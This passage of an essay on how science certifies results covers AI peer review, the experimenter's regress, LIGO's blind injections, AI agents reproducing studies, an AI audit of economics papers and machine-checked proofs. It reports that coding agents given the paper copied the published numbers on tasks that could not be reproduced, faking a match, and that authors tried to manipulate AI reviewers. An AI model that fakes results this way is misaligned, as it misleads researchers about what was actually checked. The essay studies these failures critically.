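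On the 79 papers that a human expert also scored, GPT-5's scores differed from the expert's by 0.91 points on average, Claude's by 1.09 and Gemini's by 2.73. Gemini called one paper groundbreaking and "technically flawless", but the paper's human reviewer suspected that the authors had either left experiments unfinished or presented only the positive results. No expert scored the 174 papers that the machines had screened out, so the conference could reveal which papers the machines had overrated but not whether they had wrongly rejected any.

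An editor could not have used the models' confidence ratings to decide when to call in a person, because all 751 AI reviews in Anand's data had the highest confidence rating, including those that contradicted each other. Anand suggests sending papers to people when the models disagree. That would help with those papers but would miss any mistake that all the models share.

### Giving a paper standing

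Lee warns that replacing a journal's referees with a model on the basis of this evidence can involve a fallacy called inference by false ascent. People take a measure designed for one concrete purpose, redescribe what it measures in more abstract terms, and then use it for other purposes that the abstract description covers, whether or not it suits them. The journal impact factor, a measure of how often other work cites a journal's articles, was first meant to help librarians decide which journals to buy. It came to stand for "scientific impact" in general, and institutions then used it to judge individual articles and their authors.

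Lee's main example is a set of machine-learning models that Yang, Youyou and Uzzi built in 2020 to predict whether published findings would replicate. They trained the models on 96 psychology studies that other researchers had repeated, and counted a replication as successful if the team that ran it said so. In the project that supplied the data, 39% of replications succeeded by that measure. The figure was 68% by a different measure, which counts a replication as successful if the old and new data combined give a statistically significant result in the original direction. Lee argues that this pooled measure is better suited to deciding how much confidence to have in a claim. Yang, Youyou and Uzzi trained their models on the replication teams' judgments instead, yet described them as predicting "replicability" and recommended them for improving confidence in findings.

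The same steps could lead from King and Worthington's results to a machine that decides what gets published. Their judges compared reviews written to help authors revise. The study did not test the reviews that editors use to accept or reject papers, but the more abstract description of what the judges preferred, "better review", seems to cover those too. Lee allows that there is no fallacy if a measure also proves reliable for its second purpose, but somebody has to show that it does.

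King and Worthington suggest that some journals could stop routinely using human reviews. Authors would submit a paper with an AI review, generated with the journal's official prompt, and their response to it. A human editor would read these alongside a second AI review from a private prompt, call in human referees for hard cases, and decide whether to publish the paper. Turner finds the results on improving papers persuasive, but thinks an accountable person has to decide whether a paper matters enough to publish. Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, thinks the study does not support its headline claims.

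The proposal keeps a person in charge, so it isn't a clear case of false ascent. But the editor would lose the advice of outside specialists on most papers, and we can't tell from the study how that would affect the editor's decisions. A journal could find out by randomly assigning submissions to the old and new procedures, then checking over several years which group of accepted papers needed more corrections.

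Using one model widely would also change how mistakes spread. A paper that human referees misjudge can go to another journal and get different referees, but if both journals use the same model, it may well get the same verdict. King and Worthington warn that AI reviews could push papers towards conventional arguments and conclusions. People can also manipulate AI reviewers. The Agents4Science organisers detected and rejected two submissions that tried to, but their scan may have missed others. Authors can mislead human referees too, but a method that deceives one widely used model could work at every journal that relies on it.

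Lee responds with a norm she calls Critically Engaged Pragmatism, under which scientific communities should vigorously question what an AI evaluation tool is for and whether it is reliable for that purpose. Evidence may not settle these questions, because people with the same data can still disagree about which measure suits a purpose. Lee therefore turns to Longino's conditions for criticism within a community. In Lee's view, scientists should criticise these tools and not defer to them as neutral arbiters.

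Musgrave describes a fear that prompts used for reviewing would lock in whichever views dominated a discipline when machines began reviewing. That is a danger if only a few editors can change the prompt. But a published prompt is open to criticism, unlike a referee's private standards. The model itself is harder to scrutinise. Lee points out that scientists who build on a commercial model can rewrite their prompts but cannot alter the model. King has a similar worry and asked in Times Higher Education whether OpenAI and Anthropic should be deciding what counts as good science.

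Certification by peers, then, requires more than a better review, because it also depends on how other researchers treat the reviewer's verdict. Among the AAAI-26 reviewers and committee members who answered the question, 13.8% said that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6% said that it had not. Some of those who reported no change may already have agreed with the review. Researchers could also come to give such reviews more weight. If the papers that a model approved held up for years as well as those that people approved, its approval would be a reason to rely on a new paper, much as a good record is a reason to rely on an instrument, though the community would still have to check the model's record.

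## Replication and the experimenter's regress

Harry Collins, the sociologist who objected to the claims made for BACON, argued in *Changing Order* (1985) that replication cannot settle a serious dispute by itself. Replication looks like a much better test than refereeing, because a replicator does the work again, and may get a different result, instead of judging a written account. But somebody has to judge whether the replicator did the experiment properly, and people who disagree about the result tend to disagree about that too.

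### A laser that either worked or didn't

In the early 1970s Collins followed several British laboratories that were trying to build a TEA laser, a powerful gas laser that runs at atmospheric pressure. Researchers at a Canadian defence laboratory had announced the design in 1970. No laboratory in his study got one working from written sources alone. Those that succeeded had all dealt directly with somebody who had already built one, though even that did not guarantee success. The articles left out details that turned out to matter, such as how short the wires from the capacitors had to be. This is tacit knowledge, skill that people pass on by working together and cannot fully write down. Collins added that experimental ability is invisible even in those who have it, a proposition Feiten quotes in the seminar slides *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*.

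Nobody argued about whether a finished laser worked, because a working one could vaporise concrete. A builder whose laser did nothing knew that the fault lay in his own machine and went on adjusting it. Collins's argument starts from how unusual this is at the frontier of research:

1. An experiment takes skill, and no set of instructions captures all of it. A second team may therefore fail because it lacks the skill, even if the first result was right.
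2. A replication tests a claim only if the team doing it is competent.
3. When everyone knows what the right outcome is, reaching it demonstrates competence, as with the laser.
4. When the outcome is the very thing in dispute, nobody can use it this way. Scientists need a good instrument to find out the right result, but they need the right result to find out whether the instrument is good.
5. Scientists who disagree about the result will therefore disagree about which experiments were competent, and they cannot settle one question without settling the other.
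6. Experimental results alone cannot end such a dispute, so something else has to.

The circle in step 4 is the experimenter's regress. It is inescapable only if scientists can't judge an instrument except by its result on the disputed question, and most of Collins's critics challenge that assumption.

### Weber's gravitational waves

Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts gravitational waves, which very slightly stretch and squeeze whatever they pass through. In the 1960s Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, hung a large aluminium bar from a wire in a vacuum and attached crystals that turned its vibrations into an electrical signal. A passing wave would make the bar vibrate, but so would heat in the metal or a disturbance nearby. Weber therefore ran a second bar near Chicago, about a thousand kilometres away, and looked for moments when both signals jumped.

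Some of those coincidences would be accidental. To estimate how many, he shifted one bar's record in time and counted again, since a wave could not produce matches between records from different times. He found more coincidences in the unshifted records than in the shifted ones. According to Feiten, he claimed in 1969 to have detected about seven peaks a day.

Theorists objected that a universe emitting this much gravitational radiation would soon burn itself out. Six other groups built detectors and found nothing. But Weber criticised all six experiments, and some of his critics found fault with five of them. The detectors differed from his in materials, electronics and frequency, so each null result showed at most that no waves that detector could register had arrived. If the waves came only at Weber's frequency, a bar tuned to another would have missed them. The null results made his claim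 much less likely but did not rule it out.

Other criticisms concerned how Weber handled his data. David Douglass, a physicist at the University of Rochester, discovered a programming error that had produced nearly all the coincidences on one of Weber's tapes. Weber also reported an excess of coincidences between his own detector and Douglass's, but the two laboratories had labelled their records by clocks four hours apart, so he had matched moments when no wave could have struck both detectors. That mistake was especially damaging because anyone could see, without deciding whether gravitational waves existed, that his method had found a signal where there could not have been one.

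Collins interviewed scientists in the field between 1972 and 1975 and asked how they judged the competing experiments. Their reasons included an experimenter's reputation, personality and nationality, the prestige of his university, and whether he worked in industry. Collins concluded that no set of scientific criteria could establish which findings were valid. Feiten considers this inference weak because scientists may use unscientific criteria even when scientific ones are available.

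The debate closed after Richard Garwin of IBM, whom Collins calls Q, published a particularly forceful attack. Garwin's group told Collins that an ordinary paper reporting no detection "would have just sunk without trace". By 1975 physicists largely agreed that Weber was wrong. Collins took Garwin's campaign as a sign that evidence and argument had not been enough. It could equally be that several years of evidence had accumulated and somebody had to make colleagues look at all of it together.

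### Calibration and its limits

The philosopher Allan Franklin replied that physicists had good grounds for rejecting Weber's claim without arguing in a circle. *Scientific Promise* (2026) describes the central strategy in his account as testing an instrument on something well understood. If it responds correctly, scientists have more reason to trust it on something new. Weber's critics sent electrostatic pulses into their bars to imitate the jolt from a wave. They eventually persuaded Weber to do the same, and their detectors seemed at least as sensitive as his.

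Shells and Pebbles, a history of science blog, summarises the rest of Franklin's case. The critics cross-checked their results and analysed their own data with two algorithms. The linear algorithm was better at finding the calibration pulses. Weber preferred the non-linear one, which had given him more coincidences. The critics found no gravitational waves with either.

Collins answered that calibration works only if the substitute signal resembles the real one. An electrostatic pulse pushes on one end of a bar, while a gravitational wave acts on all of it. One researcher objected to the pulses on those grounds and tried to calibrate his detector with the gravitational pull of a small rotating bar instead. In a summary on Cardiff University's website, Collins says that Weber could have refused that substitute too, because the pull of a nearby mass differs from a travelling wave. Weber did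 argue that, since his algorithm was better at finding gravitational waves, the waves could not be short pulses like those used for calibration. Collins thinks a community breaks the circle by agreeing to limit which interpretations it will consider.

Collins is right that a determined defender can reject any substitute signal. But each rejection requires a new claim about gravitational waves, which physicists can test or find implausible. To save his result, Weber had to suppose that the waves were not short pulses, and he might also have had to suppose that they avoided his rivals' frequencies. The circle is therefore better described as a position that becomes harder to defend with each such claim than as a logical trap.

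Readers often take Collins to be making a stronger claim. According to *Annotated bibliography* (2023), a guide to the philosophy of astrophysics, he thinks there is usually no rational way out of the regress. Collins says he never argued that Weber's critics were irrational or that replication was impossible. *Conflicting Expert Testimony and the Search for Gravitational Waves* (2022) finds common ground between him and Franklin by treating credibility as a kind of evidence. A physicist who learned that Weber had matched the wrong hours had good reason to doubt his next announcement, even though that reason was about Weber rather than gravitational waves.

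Later philosophers narrowed the disagreement. Hans Radder distinguished repeating a procedure from obtaining the same result by a different procedure, and argued that Collins's claims do not hold for every kind of reproducibility. Benoît Godin and Yves Gingras (2002) saw the regress as a new version of an ancient sceptical puzzle, in which every criterion of truth needs a further criterion to justify it. They argued that scientists escape it as people usually do, by offering arguments that are good enough without being conclusive.

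Uljana Feest examined a claim from psychology that listening to Mozart improves spatial reasoning. She agreed with Franklin that his strategies are valuable and with Collins that tacit knowledge is important, but thought neither had explained why scepticism about other people's experiments is useful. When a replication fails, researchers ask which details of the procedure matter, and often learn something about the effect. Slobodan Perović pointed out that physicists at the Large Hadron Collider calibrate their detectors during the same runs that they use for measurement. Calibration there is less independent of the results than Franklin supposed, but Perović denied that this brings back Collins's regress.

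### What physicists can settle in advance

The physicists who finally detected gravitational waves wrote down many of their decisions beforehand. At each of its two sites in the United States, the LIGO observatory splits a laser beam between two four-kilometre arms and compares the returning light. Analysts fixed their search programs and selection rules before examining the data that might contain a signal. They estimated the rate of accidental coincidences by shifting one site's records in time relative to the other's, much as Weber had, and set a high threshold for claiming a discovery. The first detection, in September 2015, was so strong that noise would produce an equally strong one less than once in 203,000 years.

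LIGO also tested its own physicists with blind injections, in which a few members secretly moved the observatory's mirrors as a passing gravitational wave would and kept the record sealed. In September 2010 the detectors registered a strong signal that the physicists nicknamed the Big Dog. They analysed it for months and wrote a paper announcing the discovery. In March 2011 they opened the envelope and learned that the signal was an injection.

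The exercise calibrated the programs, committees and instruments together, whether or not gravitational waves existed. Fixing the analysis in advance also meant that researchers could not change it after seeing the data, as Weber could. According to Shells and Pebbles, Collins wrote in 2011 that scientists widely believe, though nobody has decisively proved, that Weber got his results by manipulating his statistics after the fact.

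The injections had the shapes that physicists expected, so they did not test whether LIGO would detect a wave of an unexpected kind. The data also do not determine how rare a false alarm has to be or which noisy stretches of a record to throw out, so physicists have to choose. The Big Dog raised a smaller version of the regress, because physicists had to decide whether to treat the signal as real before they could calculate how likely it was to be real. When analysts shifted the records, the Big Dog's trace at one site sometimes lined up with random noise at the other and created a strong accidental coincidence. These coincidences belonged in the estimate of accidental ones only if the trace was itself noise.

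The estimate for the 2015 detection included such coincidences, which made a discovery harder to claim, and the signal still passed. A written rule can commit everyone to the choice least favourable to the claim, though it cannot prove that this choice is correct.

Shells and Pebbles argues that physicists' ready acceptance of the 2015 result undermines Collins, because there was no controversy for social factors to settle. It also considers the reply, on Collins's behalf, that the community had agreed on the method before it had the result. This reply seems right, and it explains why the procedures are valuable, since they let scientists argue about competence before anyone knows which side the answer will help.

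### Rerunning code

An AI agent that "replicates" a paper may be doing one of several things. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) uses a framework that separates work on the original data from work on new data. With the original data, a checker can rerun the original code, write new code from the description in the paper, or test whether the result holds under other reasonable choices of analysis. With new data, the checker repeats the study.

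Rerunning code is the kind of replication closest to building a laser, because the checker knows what should come out. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave agents 221 tasks from 54 papers. Ten tasks were impossible because data or code was missing, and the rest used only results that had come out identically in three manual runs. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 fully reproduced 78.0% of the papers, compared with 35.8% for Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex. Much of the difference came from Codex's trouble with missing software packages and with file paths that worked only on the original authors' computers.

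The researchers also gave the agents the published paper and, in a further test, told them to look for defensible analyses whose results came closest to the paper's.

| What the agent received | Claude Code, all tasks | Codex, all tasks | Claude Code, impossible tasks | Codex, impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 93.4% | 62.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Code, data and paper | 94.5% | 65.4% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
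| Code, data, paper and instruction to match it | 94.1% | 74.1% | 70.0% | 60.0% |

On the impossible tasks, the correct answer was that nobody could reproduce the result from the material supplied, but agents that had read the paper often copied the published number instead. Knowing the right outcome helps a laser builder, who cannot fake a hole in a block of concrete, but an agent can fake a match by writing down the number. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the instruction, but for Claude Code the paper alone did at least as much harm. With ten tasks and three runs each, the gap between 63.3% and 70.0% is only two answers.

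The high success rate matters most when an agent fails. Brodeur (2026) reports that a large project led by the Institute for Replication found more than 85% of published claims to be computationally reproducible. Suppose that 85 claims in 100 are reproducible, and that an agent never appears to reproduce any of the other 15. If it succeeds on 93% of the reproducible claims, as Claude Code roughly did, it will fail on about 6 of them, so about seven in ten of its failures will come from problems in the papers' materials. If it succeeds on only 60%, like Codex, it will fail on 34 reproducible claims, and about seven in ten of its failures will come from the agent's own errors. People who already knew the answers calibrated the agents by measuring these success rates.

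A successful rerun shows only that the code produces the published number. If the researchers coded a variable backwards, every rerun will repeat the mistake.

### Reanalysing the data

Kohler and colleagues had AI agents try to reproduce published results without the original code. They started with 48 economics and political science papers that the Institute for Replication had classed as fully reproducible. A language model extracted a description of each paper's methods and blanked out the numbers in its tables. An agent then received the description, the data and the empty tables, and wrote its own program to fill in the tables. The researchers hid the results because, in earlier versions, agents that could see them often copied them.

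Depending on the agent, 75% to 91% of the estimated effects had the same sign as in the original paper. Guessing "positive" every time would have matched 68% of the signs. The best agent, which ran GPT-5.4, produced about 86% of the estimates it was asked for. More than 80% of those were within 1.96 original standard errors of the original estimate, roughly the usual margin for sampling error.

The agents had no code to follow, so they had to decide how the original analyses were done. One paper did not disclose how its data recorded political parties. One agent assumed that the code 100 meant Democrats, another assumed 200, and the original program showed that 200 was right. Kohler and colleagues attributed the largest share of discrepancies to papers that described their methods incompletely or wrongly. But a language model made those attributions, and when people checked 49 of them, they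 confirmed 33 and were unsure about 10. It was often hard to tell who was at fault, even when both programs were available to compare.

The agents' results also varied between runs. When two of the agents repeated the work on 20 papers, between a quarter and a third of the estimates compared across runs differed by more than 1.96 times the original standard error. A single run is therefore not enough evidence to accuse an author of error.

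A checker who tries other reasonable analyses can no longer judge the check by whether it reproduces the original number, so the experimenter's regress returns in full. In the project that Brodeur describes, 72% of statistically significant estimates stayed significant and kept their direction when other researchers reanalysed the data. More experienced teams found less robustness. They may be better at detecting fragile results, or better at finding an analysis in which a sound result fails. Telling which is true would require already knowing how robust the results were.

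*Replication reflections* expresses the same worry, that a bad reanalysis may discredit a reasonable study merely by giving a different answer. It proposes that critics justify a reanalysis before running it. One way is to show that the new method gives better answers than the old one under the original study's assumptions. Like calibration, this would test the method without using the disputed result. It also has the same weakness as calibration, because a critic who rejects the original assumptions has to argue that others are more plausible.

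In *The Coming Replication Revolution*, the political scientist Roger Pielke describes using Claude Code to repeat his own 1999 study, which had found that hurricanes did much more damage in the United States in La Niña years than in El Niño years. The finding held. His updated analysis used a newer record of sea temperatures, a stricter definition of the two conditions and a newer method of adjusting damage for growth. The number of El Niño years between 1925 and 1997 fell from 22 to 20. All three changes are defensible. If the finding had disappeared, Pielke would have had to work out whether the changes or the original paper was to blame.

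### New data and new materials

Agents are weaker when they have to start from a claim and find their own evidence. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) used 39 studies from the social and behavioural sciences that human teams had already repeated with new data. The original finding held up in 20 and failed in 19. The agents could plan and run an analysis, but they struggled to find suitable new data, and the researchers gave them a prepared dataset for the later stages. The models tested, of which GPT-5 was the newest, are no longer current.

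Like any benchmark, this one needs an answer key, and it uses the human team's conclusion. This ends the regress by convention. If a human team had done its replication badly, an agent that did better and reached a different conclusion would lose marks.

*PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 93 tasks from 12 research areas, many of which required scientific simulation software. The best agent earned 59.08% of the available credit but fully reproduced only 13.98% of the tasks. Agents often built a plausible model and got it to run, but were weakest at validation, where they had to show that the output supported the claim.

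With success rates this low, a failed replication is weak evidence against the original study. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) reports that Faraday, an agent built for this, failed to replicate several results that its developers were confident were sound. They therefore draw no conclusions about a paper when Faraday fails to replicate it. This policy is sensible for an unproven instrument, but it means that Faraday's results can only count in a paper's favor. Weber also set aside the replications that went against him, but Faraday's developers doubt their own instrument and can keep testing it on results that nobody disputes.

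*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes an agent that tried to reproduce calculations from 111 papers in computational physics and raised substantive concerns about roughly two fifths of them. How many of those concerns are justified depends on how often the agent flags sound papers.

None of these agents had to prepare a sample or keep a delicate instrument stable. *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026) predicts that agents may soon be allowed to collect new data by recruiting people for online studies. In a chemistry laboratory, automation might weaken the first step of Collins's argument. A robot's log can record every volume and temperature, including details a human expert would not think to mention, and a second robot of the same design could follow it exactly. The second robot would also repeat any fault in that design. If a different machine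 got a different result, scientists would again have to ask which machine was working.

### The audit of Saez and Zucman

In late October 2026, a dispute in economics showed what can happen when checking becomes easy and the right answer is unknown. Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, of the University of California, Berkeley, have published influential estimates showing that income and wealth in the United States are increasingly concentrated among the richest households. California was about to vote on Proposition 40, a one-time 5% tax on billionaires' wealth. According to KJZZ's *Two economists studied California's billionaire tax. They reached wildly different conclusions* (2026), Zucman supported the measure and had co-written an influential analysis estimating that it could raise about $100 billion.

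Six days before the vote, the economist Tyler Cowen publicised an anonymous audit of their research on his blog. *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI* (Kelkar, 2026) describes how two AI agents, one based on Claude and the other on ChatGPT, tried to replicate the analysis in the papers, and a third checked the results. Pielke reports that the audit covered 138 papers and identified 147 serious problems, 53 classed as major defects and 94 as major contested choices. The auditor found nothing that overturned the core result of any paper, and concluded that the direction of the main results generally held up but the headline magnitudes often did not. The auditor published the findings but not the code or data behind them.

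*Proposición 40*, a column in the Colombian newspaper El Espectador, reports that Cowen called for a radical re-evaluation of the research and its implications for policy. Zucman called the audit an "AI hit job" and Cowen a "merchant of doubt". He objected to the timing and said many of the supposed errors were methodological choices. He added that his and Saez's code and data were public and that other researchers had scrutinised the work for years. Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, used AI to argue that the audit was itself biased. Pielke, who expects AI to make replication far more common, thought that an audit nobody could replicate was not worth attention. On 3 November, 53% of voters rejected the tax.

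The audit's findings are unverified. Nobody outside the audit can rerun what the agents did, and Furman's reply does not settle whether any particular finding is right. The number of findings is not much help either, because a long list of flagged issues is evidently normal even for papers that leading journals accept. El Espectador says that the audit listed more than 2,000 errors, about 15 a paper. The Hindustan Times' *AI is swallowing maths. Is economics next?*, reprinted from The Economist, describes a similar exercise on 100 papers that the top five economics journals had recently accepted. AI models, with a human reviewer checking the serious errors, flagged 4,158 issues, about 42 a paper, and found at least one grave error in one paper in ten. The two exercises may have counted differently.

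Releasing the code would settle some of the 53 alleged defects, because others could check it for errors such as a misplaced decimal or a dropped row of data. It would help much less with the 94 contested choices. A long-running argument about Saez and Zucman's work illustrates this kind of choice. American tax returns do not record most wealth, so economists infer it from the income it yields. A household that reports $1,000 of interest has $50,000 in savings if the return is 2%, but only $25,000 if it is 4%. Economists disagree about how much higher the returns of the rich are than everyone else's. An agent can calculate the consequences of every rate in seconds, but it cannot determine from those calculations which rate is correct.

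So the participants judged one another, as Weber's contemporaries had. Zucman pointed to years of scrutiny by other researchers and to Cowen's connection with the investor Peter Thiel. Readers could not judge the auditor in the same way, because the auditor was anonymous. Some of this is ordinary political combat, but some is reasonable. When people cannot inspect a method, the record and interests of whoever used it are among the few things they can judge it by.

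The auditor could have given economists more evidence by running the same agents on papers with known errors and on papers that experts had checked and found sound. This would have shown how often the agents missed an error or reported one that wasn't there. Economists could still have objected, as Collins would predict, that the test papers were unlike Saez and Zucman's, but they would have been arguing about a measured error rate.

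The auditor could also have put the findings to the authors first. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes audits at the MLSys conference in which an agent identified problems, authors repaired or clarified them, and the agent checked their responses. It warns that mistakes in an audit can still lead auditors to condemn a correct result. Kelkar thinks that cheap replication could help science when the two sides cooperate, but will produce an endless series of papers and counter-replications when they are hostile. He thinks nothing was gained in this case.

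## Proof checking in mathematics

The argument over the audit of Saez and Zucman dragged on partly because economists had no agreed way to tell a good check from a bad one. Mathematicians come closer to having one. Software can now test each step of a proof against fixed rules, so if machines can take over certification in any field, they should be able to do so in mathematics.

### Why mathematicians believe theorems

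De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, denied that mathematicians believe theorems because somebody has checked every step. They were arguing against program verification, the attempt to prove formally that software meets its specification. Its advocates took mathematics as their model, so the three computer scientists asked how mathematics works.

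On their account, a mathematician who thinks she has a proof first explains it to a colleague. If the proof survives, she writes it up and referees read it. Other mathematicians then retell it in their own words, find shorter versions and use the theorem in proofs of their own. Each retelling is another chance to notice a mistake, and a false theorem will probably contradict something else eventually. Most theorems never get this far. Koenig (2014), in *Social Processes and the Design of Programming Languages*, cites their remark that mathematicians publish hundreds of thousands of theorems a year, and that only a tiny fraction are understood and believed by any sizable group.

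A program verification is too long and dull for anyone to retell. De Millo and colleagues therefore concluded that it would never go through the social process that mathematical proofs do, and so would never earn the same belief.

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport answered them that year. In a later note on his *Letter to the Editor*, he says the paper made excellent observations but offered a false choice between ignoring verification completely and accepting an unrealistic view of it. Only the most naive proponents of verification held that view, he says, though he concedes there were quite a few of them. Later advocates of verification mostly accepted that proof is social. They argued that machine checking would help mathematicians collaborate, since nobody would have to recheck a collaborator's steps.

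### What Thurston wanted from a proof

The geometer William Thurston thought that truth was only part of what mathematicians want. His 1994 paper *On proof and progress in mathematics* asked how mathematicians advance human understanding of their subject. One of his examples was the four-colour theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved in 1976 by using a computer to work through a great many cases. Thurston thought the controversy that followed arose because people wanted to know why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about whether it was.

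Thurston had learned the same lesson from his own career. As a young man he proved results about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers, so quickly that other mathematicians left the field. He decided he had given them answers when they wanted a way of thinking. *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019) quotes a later remark of his: "Mathematics only exists in a living community of mathematicians that spreads understanding".

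Thurston also had his own work to defend, because Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had used it as an example when they criticised mathematicians who announce results without full proofs. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote his essay often forget this. In *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, Jaffe and Quinn complained that he had steered the discussion away from whether readers can rely on the published record.

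One of Thurston's examples supports both sides. Experts believed Andrew Wiles's 1993 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem because of its high-level ideas, long before they could check the details. They were right about the ideas, but the details contained a serious gap, which took Wiles and Richard Taylor about a year to repair.

### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is software for writing proofs in a formal language and checking them. In Lean, the one that most of this year's claims rely on, a user enters definitions, a statement and its proof. Lean turns the proof into a complete record of elementary steps. A small program called the kernel then checks each step against fixed logical rules, such as the rule that B follows from A and "if A then B". The kernel rejects the proof if any step fails.

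Readers need to trust only the kernel that checks the proof, wherever the proof came from, even if a language model produced thousands of bad arguments before one passed. They also need to know that the author has not slipped in an unproved assumption, which they can check by having Lean list every axiom the proof depends on. Most Lean users build on Mathlib, a shared library of formal definitions and theorems.

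The kernel cannot tell whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Suppose a student hopes to refute Fermat's Last Theorem, which implies that no two positive whole-number cubes add up to a third. She writes:

```
theorem cubes : ∃ a b c : Nat, a^3 + b^3 = c^3 := ⟨0, 1, 1, rfl⟩
```

The statement, before the `:=`, is that there are natural numbers a, b and c with a³ + b³ = c³. The proof supplies 0, 1 and 1, and `rfl` makes the kernel calculate and compare both sides. Since 0³ + 1³ = 1³, the kernel correctly accepts the proof. But the student meant the numbers from 1 upwards, and Lean's `Nat` starts at 0, so she has proved something trivial. If she adds the condition that a and b are greater than 0, the statement becomes false and no proof will pass.

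This mistake is easy to spot in one line but much harder to spot in a statement that rests on hundreds of earlier definitions. De Millo and colleagues opened an earlier version of their paper with a question from the logician J. Barkley Rosser, who asked how anyone could show that a precise definition of logical correctness matched his vague intuitive one. A formal proof cannot show this, because the intuitive definition is not formal.

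### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long asked whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can develop a singularity, a point where the speed grows without limit. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an unreleased model had shown that such a singularity can form. The company released a written proof and a Lean formalisation. According to an account quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents needed about 88 hours for the proof, and another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more to formalise and verify it. In the construction, a smooth outside force drives a fluid that starts at rest. The Brighter Side of News' *Can AI solve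 a Millennium Prize problem?* describes this as one of the routes that Clay's wording allows.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. But in October, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that the formal proof was not a translation of the written one.

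They explain the problem with a small example. The task is to prove that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a proof that factorised p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. That factorisation is wrong, since at x = 0 it gives −1 while p(0) is 1. The model found the correct one, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid Lean proof, but the argument the user had submitted was still wrong.

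The written proof and the Lean code also differ for Navier–Stokes. At one point the written proof bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five, so the Lean result is weaker. Elsewhere the two versions reach different bounds by different arguments. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean code gives no reason to think the written proof is right, so the proof needs the same refereeing as any other paper. They do not claim that it is wrong.

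Hansen believes that the code does solve the problem, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. Mathematicians would then have good grounds for accepting the theorem, but a written explanation that nobody has certified.

The Clay Mathematics Institute has not awarded the prize, and OpenAI does not intend to claim it. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the institute's rules require an eligible publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. In late November, the Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) counted the Poincaré conjecture as the only Millennium problem solved before that month's new claims. One of those claims was a 79-page paper by Levent Alpöge of Anthropic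 and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, which produces a singularity without any outside force. Nobody outside their team had checked it, and they had not released a numerical certificate on which the proof depends.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts generated by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, and that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

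About 42% of OpenAI's main results have a Lean formalisation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If each of the 372 families has one main result, about 156 are formalised. The rest exist only as written arguments, although OpenAI has promised more formalisations. The company calls the manuscripts raw research data and warns that some unformalised results could contain errors.

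OpenAI withdrew three of the papers the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 other papers, in some cases to repair a proof. Reports disagree about who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* gives OpenAI's account that an internal audit found it, while Infobae's later article credits outside experts.

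Outsiders have checked the remaining 719 papers only piecemeal. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable, with some errors, possibly serious, among those without Lean proofs. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that an independent panel of mathematicians advised OpenAI on the release but has not endorsed the findings. Most of the collection is therefore published but not certified, as Mendel's paper was in 1866, although mathematicians have noticed the collection.

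### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how far the count of prime numbers strays from a standard estimate. On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of it that he had developed with Anthropic's Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and he admits that he does not yet understand all of it.

A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it. They gave four grounds:

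1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people had tried it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The theorem that Alpöge proved is exactly Mathlib's statement. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did several other checkers that different people had written in different programming languages.

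Sutherland checked the proof himself and found that it depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The volunteers also worked from an inert export of the proof so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

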